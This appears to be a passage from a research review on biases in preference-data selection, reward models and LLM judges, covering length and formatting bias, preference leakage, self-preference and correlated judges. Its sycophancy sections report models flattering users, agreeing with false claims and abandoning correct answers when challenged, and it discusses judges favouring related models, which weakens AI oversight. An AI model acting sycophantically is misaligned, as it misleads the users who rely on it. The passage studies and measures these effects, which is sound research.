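Wang and colleagues trace the preference to the first token of each step. This token is hard to predict because the reasoning could continue in several directions, but it lowers the average log-probability less in a long step, where many easy tokens follow. In one of their examples, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." has a first-token log-probability of −6.69 and an average of −2.15. A 67-token step that also starts with "But again" has a first-token log-probability of −5.48 but an average of −0.41. Without the first token, the averages would be about −1.5 and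 −0.3, which closes only a third of the gap.

They tried two corrections. One leaves the first tokens out of the average. The other uses regression to estimate how the share of first tokens affects a solution's score, then subtracts that effect, much as the LC win rate removes the effect of length. The corrections raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks by 6.3 and 9.1 points over Local LP, the better of two earlier rules. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on different selections, including one that used the regression-corrected score in reverse.

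| Solutions selected | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 16.7 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 33.3 |
| Best by Local LP | 19.2 | 20.8 | 71.6 | 34.1 |
| Highest corrected score | 31.7 | 30.8 | 80.0 | 42.8 |
| Lowest corrected score | 29.2 | 28.3 | 77.4 | 39.7 |

The last row shows that even the solutions the corrected rule ranked lowest were better training data than those Local LP picked, for all four models on all four benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding the skew, and little came from using log-probability to find good solutions. The comparison did not include five randomly chosen solutions per problem, which might have done nearly as well as the corrected rule.

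According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier rules also took too many solutions from a single source model, so step length may partly reflect which model wrote the solution. Either way, the benchmarks are scored against known answers rather than by a judge, so the trained models' lower scores mean that the skew made them worse at mathematics.

### How little biased data a reward model needs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied how skewed data affects the reward model. They first measured existing preferences by taking 200 responses for each of several features, removing only that feature, and testing which version a model preferred. GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval 2.0 judge, preferred responses with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emojis 86.8% and with a list 75.8%, counting ties as half. A selection rule that made a model use more bold text could therefore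 raise its AlpacaEval score without improving its answers, even after length control.

Preference datasets differ in how strongly they favour long responses. In AlpacaEval's comparisons, the response GPT-4 preferred was on average 36% longer than the other. The figure was 20% for human votes on Chatbot Arena and 13% for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback is less biased because GPT-4 scored separate qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving one general verdict.

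To see how much biased data it takes to change a reward model, they tested bold text and lists in separate models. For each format, they removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained it and trained a baseline model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the formatting and the rejected one did not. The table shows how often the resulting models preferred the formatted version of a response.

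| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. But nothing offset those pairs, because the baseline data contained no formatted responses that lost. Ordinary data contains some, so the same few hundred pairs would probably matter less there.

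A reward model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, with the formatting left in and nothing added, preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues had kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point, but they did not train on unselected pairs, so the effect of this margin rule is unknown.

Deleting all pairs with bold text or lists removed the bias but left only 43% of the data. Accuracy on RewardBench fell in all four categories, for example from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. They conclude that filtering is not enough. They did not test a random 43% of the data, which would have shown whether the loss came from the missing formatted pairs or from having fewer pairs. Training the reward model to give two scores, one tied to the amount of formatting and the other kept independent of it, worked better. It brought the preference for bold text and lists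 down to between 50% and 53% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Finally, they used the reward models to select training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. All the resulting models used more bold text and lists than the original, including the one whose reward model was trained without any formatted pairs. When they ran several rounds of generation and training, the first round, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as a single round on 60,000, and later rounds added more.

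### When people share the preference

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, to separate bias from preferences that users share. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote a response to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both rewrites include the other changes GPT-4o tends to make. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

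The four reward models were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, averaged over the five features.

- They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.
- They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.
- They chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs.
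- They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but so did people, roughly, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs.

Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) departed from people most on length and vagueness.

These results are easy to misread without the human votes. People rejected the jargon, so choosing it 47.5% of the time is not as neutral as the rate suggests. They liked the structure, so choosing it 89.5% of the time is not necessarily a serious bias. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for lists could also be misread without human votes for comparison.

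The human votes are not a reliable standard for every feature. For length, the reported agreement between raters implies that they were unanimous on only about one pair in six, roughly what chance would produce. Raters agreed much more on vagueness, but the three raters for that feature were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose the structured response much more often, 89.5% of the time, which suggests that training amplified a moderate imbalance. Jargon does not fit this pattern, because when only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, slightly more often than the models later chose it. Perhaps jargon in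 ordinary responses tends to accompany expert content, and the models kept rewarding it even when GPT-4o had added it without such content.

Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds pairs that contradict the unwanted pattern. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the resulting pairs. Between 750 and 1,000 examples per feature were enough to change the models' preferences. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the last column.

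| Feature | Change in preference for it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The method clearly repaired vagueness and jargon. It reduced the models' preference for long responses but did not measurably improve their predictions of which response people would choose. For structure, it removed a preference that people shared. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired reward models, so the effect on its responses, and on a judge's verdicts, remains unknown.

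### Less reliance on style at larger scale

The reward models in the experiments above were fairly small or were trained on modest datasets. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. They measured how strongly the models' choices correlated with which answer was longer or had more markdown. Both correlations tended to fall as the data and the models grew, but neither fell as low as the corresponding correlation for the human votes, so even the largest model relied on style more than the votes justified.

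The models first learned the common pattern, in which the longer answer wins. Very early in training, they were right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. Pairs that favour the shorter answer therefore seem to eventually teach a reward model not to rely on length.

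This could be a problem for data selection, which makes the training set smaller. If DPO follows the same course, training on a few thousand pairs might end while the model still relies heavily on length. The results for BeeS do not show this. By the third round, its models' answers were slightly shorter than those of models trained on all the pairs. The evidence from *WorldPM* also covers only length and markdown, and the correlations come from the same website as the training data.

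A reward model used as a filter can also pass on its own preferences. Wang and colleagues used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to discard StackExchange pairs in which it scored the losing answer higher. Training on the discarded pairs produced models with nearly the opposite preferences. They conclude that such filtering teaches the new model to judge like the old one. They also conclude that the discarded votes reflect real human preferences, but this is doubtful. On questions with known answers, models trained on the discarded pairs picked the correct response only about 36% of the time, so many of those votes probably favoured worse answers. Filtering also raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for noisier data from Quora, but made little difference for StackExchange.

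The choice of benchmark affects how this progress appears. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and used their reward models to pick the best. As training went on, the chosen responses became shorter. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value conciseness, scores kept improving until the 72-billion-parameter model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, raw win rates closely followed response length, and the same model did best after 0.6 million pairs. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval would have kept that early version, which preferred long responses more strongly than later versions did.

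## Judges related to the model that wrote or labelled the data

A model trained on another model's responses picks up their tone, formatting and turns of phrase along with their content. If the model that wrote the responses, or a related one, then acts as judge, it may prefer the trained model for those stylistic features. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this bias. Length control cannot remove it because it does not adjust for style.

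They distinguish three ways in which a judge can be related to the model that produced the data:

- Same model: one model both produces the data and judges the result.
- Inheritance: one of the two learned from the other's outputs, or is a fine-tuned version of it.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes of one model line, such as GPT, and probably share much of their design and training data.

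### Measuring the leakage

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each generated responses to the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of responses. They used base models because instruction-tuned ones might already have been trained on another model's outputs. They then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs, using the three models that had generated the responses as judges.

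Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score for models i and j is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)+\text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

where A_j is the corresponding average for the student of j. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, but Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two. Gemini's figure for its own student, 63.2%, is 16.9% above the corresponding average, so the score is 18.4%. When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates, which here is 18.3 points.

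The table gives the scores in percent, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini and Claude | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
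| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The score compares two judges with each other, so it cannot show which of them is biased. Three people therefore voted on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with their votes, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The score also misses bias that both judges share. If GPT-4o and Llama favoured GPT-4o's style equally, for example, the score would be near zero.

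### When the leakage is strong

Li and colleagues varied the conditions for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Condition | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training responses | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Judge's student wrote them, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| Judge's student wrote them, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 |
| Judge from the same series as the writer | 10.1 | 7.6 |
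| Judge from an older series | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Judge's responses used as examples in the prompt | −4.2 | −1.1 |

A judge's preference can thus carry over from one student to another. It carries over much less strongly through labels than through text. In the DPO experiment, the students first learned from human-written instruction data, and GPT-4o or Gemini then only chose between two existing responses to each prompt.

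Leakage also rose steadily with the share of training data that the judge wrote. Li and colleagues mixed in 30% to 90% human-written data or data from various other models, and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. Leakage was weakest on mathematics questions and stronger on writing and programming, where several answers can be good.

The judges could not recognise their own students' answers. When asked to pick their student's answer out of two, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a small classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contain distinctive features, which a judge can favour without recognising which model wrote the answer.

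Some of those features are stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for those of Llama and Gemini. Warning the judge about the bias did not help. On pairs with human votes, GPT-4's errors favoured related models by 17.8 points without a warning and 18.3 with one. Calibrating its verdicts on separate examples reduced this bias to 7.3 points.

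### Self-preference and the problem of quality

In self-preference, a judge favours its own text rather than another model's, as it does in preference leakage. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own output above texts that human annotators consider equally good, and finds that this bias grows with the model's ability to recognise its own writing.

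A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. One solution is to compare the judge's scores with an outside standard. For each response the judge wrote, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment from the judge's own score.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers and looked at cases where only one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong.

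Even the 86% may not be self-preference, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. It counts only the judge's extra preference for its own answer as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the originally measured effect remained.

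That average hides large differences between judges, partly because it includes some that favoured their own bad answers less than other models' bad answers. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the remaining self-preference was zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, but 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Researchers usually choose strong judges, so the average may understate the self-preference of the judges they use. However, GPT-4 showed no self-preference on news summaries with this control.

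*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports no significant self-preference on any dimension after controlling for quality. Of its ten judges, Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge ranked those selections highly too.

The evidence for a preference within model families is stronger. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare answers by models from the same four families. No judge rated its own text. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

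| Family that wrote the answer | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each raised their own family's score by 0.076. Simply comparing a judge's score for its own family with its scores for the others would make Qwen look heavily biased (+0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), because Qwen's answers were better.

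Judges favoured answers from their own model family by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and controlling for human votes on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it per token. Accounting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it, although the analysis does not establish cause and effect. The true effect could be larger, because more than half of the verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted those as ties.

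In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score their own and one another's image captions, then adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each writer did. All 12 favoured their own captions, and some related models favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues suggest that reused components and overlapping instruction data are responsible. They measured each preference in standard deviations, so even a consistent preference could be small in practice.

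### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

When AlpacaEval 2.0 is used to test a model trained on UltraFeedback, the judge is the model that wrote the reference answers, and it is also related to the model that labelled UltraFeedback. These two relationships affect a selection experiment differently.

If GPT-4 Turbo prefers its own reference answers, every tested model wins less often. Suppose two models would win 20% and 25% of comparisons under a fair judge. A self-preference of 0.3 in log-odds lowers these rates to about 15.6% and 19.8%. The gap between the models shrinks from 5 points to 4.2, but their ranking stays the same.

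Leakage from the labels can increase a gain. In the earlier toy example, the log-odds of the selected-data model beating the full-data model were q + ℓ, for quality and length. With leakage in place of length, they become

$$q+\lambda\,(t_S-t_F)$$

where t_S and t_F measure how much of GPT-4's taste the selected and full data teach, and λ is the strength of the judge's preference for that taste. If one model learned from UltraFeedback and the other from human votes, t_F could be close to zero and most of the leakage would remain. When both learn from UltraFeedback, t_S and t_F may be nearly equal and the leakage cancels.

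The bias from a judge's relation to the labeller does not cancel out between selection methods if one method favours pairs that more strongly reflect the labeller's preferences. Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps in GPT-4's scores could do this. BeeS could do it less directly, because on UltraFeedback its implicit margin favours pairs whose labels agree with what a small model learned from GPT-4's other labels. A selection rule could also keep more responses written by models related to the judge, which would add the stronger leakage that comes from imitating text.

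The DPO experiment gives a rough estimate of the size of this bias. Its AlpacaEval score of 2.7% corresponds to a log-odds difference of about 0.11 between the two judges. If the selected data produced all of that effect and the full data none, a win rate of 15% would rise by about 1.4 points. That is too little to explain the 7 to 10 points by which BeeS beat random pairs with the Llama-3 base model, but it is enough to matter for length-controlled gains of about 2 points over the full data. The estimate could be too low for a rule that picks the pairs that most strongly show GPT's influence, which Li and colleagues did not test. The bias may affect gains on Arena-Hard more, because the DPO experiment's score there was nearly three times as high.

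A direct test would have two models label the same pairs, apply the same selection rule to both sets of labels, and use both models to judge the results. None of the selection experiments discussed so far did this, but three came close.

- Zhang and colleagues, who avoid extreme pairs, used GLM-4-Plus or Qwen3-32B as judge for models trained on UltraFeedback. Their gains over random pairs therefore do not depend on GPT-4 judging data that it had labelled. They also included a baseline that selects pairs by GPT-4's score gap. Having GPT-4 judge the same models would show how much a related judge adds.
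- Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 models both to label UltraFeedback pairs and to judge the results, and active selection still did no better than random. Their rule chose pairs before the labels existed, however, so it had little opportunity to concentrate the labeller's taste.
- Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as labeller, judge and opponent. If large gaps in its ratings concentrated its taste, the win rate should have risen steadily with the minimum margin, but it did not. The shrinking number of pairs may have hidden an effect.

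### Changing the judge

The simplest check is to repeat the evaluation with a judge from another company, as Zhao and colleagues did with PaLM 2. If the gain shrinks, the first judge's bias may have contributed to it. If the gain remains, either the selected data produced a better model or both judges share the bias. For example, several judges from different companies prefer markdown, so a gain from extra formatting would remain after switching from one to another.

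Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, show that judges also favour models whose answers resemble their own. They measured similarity by how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

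Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the tested model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues conclude that preventing a judge from evaluating itself is not enough. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which could make it harder to find an independent judge.

Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

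$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On RewardBench's preference pairs, they were equivalent to 2.0. When all nine agreed on the sentence test, they contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators 9% of the time.

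The three most correlated pairs of judges in that test came from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than others, although the difference was larger on RewardBench. Kohli's figures do not establish that judges share a taste, since they can also make the same error because an item is hard or ambiguous. The correlation also depends on the panel and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.17 for one set of judges. At that level, nine judges would be worth about 3.8 independent votes.

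A second judge is most useful if it lacks the particular bias that researchers suspect. Hou and colleagues argue that agreement with human votes can hide a judge's individual biases, and they recommend measuring those biases before choosing a judge. If a selection rule makes answers longer, a judge that ignores length is a better check than a more accurate one that rewards it. To check for leakage, researchers need a second judge whose scores do not depend on the labeller's style, and choosing one from a different company does not guarantee that.

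## Whether selection favours sycophantic answers

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Length control does not correct for it. If preference data, reward models or LLM judges favour sycophantic answers, a selection rule might keep more of the examples that teach sycophancy. Showing that selection makes models more sycophantic would still require separate evidence.

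### What preference data reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, where crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen, though no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

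This analysis cannot separate sycophancy from correct agreement. When the user is right, a response that agrees with them also matches their beliefs, and people should prefer it.

Requests for personal advice often have no right answer, so *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, measured how far a response protects the user's self-image. The paper applied four of its measures to 1,404 advice queries from three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect, hedging language than rejected ones, but did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing or suggested only coping strategies instead of action. The preferences therefore seem to have favoured a reassuring manner more than a failure to challenge the user. Only 99 of the queries came from UltraFeedback, so the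 result is weak evidence about that dataset, which many preference-selection experiments use.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for whether the user was right. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the validity of the user's claim and to rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

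| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well. But in Chatbot Arena, the largest gaps in the table are for contested and invalid moral claims, where it would often be better to disagree. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 7 points, but a 23-point gap would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

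The comparison also does not adjust for other qualities, so an agreeable response may have won because it was clearer or more complete. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features but not for whether the user was right.

Training can amplify even a small preference for agreement. If a response agreeing with a mistaken user beats an otherwise equal correction 53% of the time, its reward is 0.12 higher under the Bradley–Terry model. Training that optimally balances reward against drift from the starting model then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.12/β), where β is the weight given to drift. When β is 0.1, that factor is about 3.3, so a model that wrongly agreed on 10% of such prompts before training would do so on 27% afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general form of this argument. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and a reward for accuracy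 may counteract the effect.

### Reward models and LLM judges

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Claude 2's training. The model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

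Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% may largely reflect a preference for detail. Crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

LLM judges seem to favour sycophantic answers more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Their three LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The four reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the pairs. Training them on pairs designed to discourage sycophancy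 raised this figure to 44.4%, but with 100 pairs the increase could easily be due to chance.

A judge's preference for flattery could slightly inflate the measured gain from data selection. Suppose that two models are equally good, but on 5% of prompts only the model trained on selected data flatters the user. A judge that chooses the flattering answer 80% of the time on those prompts would give that model a win rate of 51.5% instead of 50%. The effect would be larger on a benchmark with many opinionated prompts.

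The instructions given to a judge can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used an LLM judge with these criteria to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. For each of 20 values, they compared criteria that emphasised the value with criteria that emphasised its opposite.

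The emphasised values led to inappropriate agreement on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for neutral criteria. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy, and the difference had the same sign for all of them. With 20 random values, the sign varied. Selection methods that have an LLM rate "helpfulness" could have the same problem, depending on how the prompt defines it.

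Optimising against a reward model can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the reward model. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) studied feedback sycophancy, in which a model praises a poem more when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it. They generated up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As the number of comments grew, sycophancy fell with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, but rose with UltraRM, which was trained on both human and synthetic preferences.

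One possible explanation is that synthetic preferences lack the human liking for agreement, although the model that produced Starling's preferences was itself sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may instead have been too small to learn the pattern. The two reward models differ in both size and data, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The result also depended on the optimisation method. Starling-LM, a language model trained against Starling-RM by reinforcement learning, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

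### How much sycophancy is there before preference training?

If human preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models whose developers had released a copy, or checkpoint, from each stage of training. It used three benchmarks, on which higher scores mean more sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. An opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, and ELEPHANT covers advice and moral judgments.

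| Benchmark | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
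| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

The instruction-tuned checkpoint always scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four were in OLMo 3. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, from 81.8 to 93.5, came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

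The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because a model that ignored the user's views would still agree about half the time on the opinion test. If we count only agreement above 50%, Tülu 3's instruction-tuned checkpoint was 83% as sycophantic as its preference-trained version. Instruction tuning also did not increase every kind of sycophancy. On SycEval, all three instruction-tuned checkpoints scored lower for sycophancy than their base models, although base models often write malformed answers that are hard to score.

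Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Instruction data and preference data had similar averages in two of the three model families, but instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets were instruction datasets. Many of these involve personas and contain words like "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

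In these findings, most of the measured sycophancy was present by the end of instruction tuning, the stage for which AlpaGasus, Cherry, DEITA and the rule that keeps the longest responses all select examples. A quality rater that gives higher scores to a warm, reassuring tone could keep too many examples that teach agreement, before the developer has chosen any preference pairs.

But the number of examples is a poor measure of how much each stage contributes. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and the chosen responses activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones in all three families. Human preferences may also have had an indirect effect, because much of the instruction data came from models that had already undergone preference training.

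### Sycophancy from pairs that look harmless

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO had a much larger effect on OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 MMLU questions that every tested model answered correctly, then challenged the answer with one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?" The instruction-tuned checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint 32%. On SycEval, which uses longer and increasingly forceful rebuttals, the instruction-tuned checkpoint already changed its answer about 60% of the time, which may have left less room for an increase. For Tülu 3, they also found a slight fall after DPO.

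They traced most of OLMo 3's increase to how its developers built the preference pairs. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses produced 0.6%. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half the increase from the full dataset.

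To test whether this pattern was general, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teacher models. ln(s_C/s_R) explained 76% of the variation between the trained models, where s_C is how often the teacher behind the chosen responses gave in and s_R is how often the teacher behind the rejected ones did. Instruction tuning on the chosen responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO, so the contrast with the rejected responses mattered too.

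Almost none of this is visible in the text of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time. An audit like the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues would probably have cleared this dataset, yet training on it more than doubled the model's sycophancy. Weak effects in such audits therefore don't guarantee that a dataset is safe to train on.

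### Selection aimed at sycophancy

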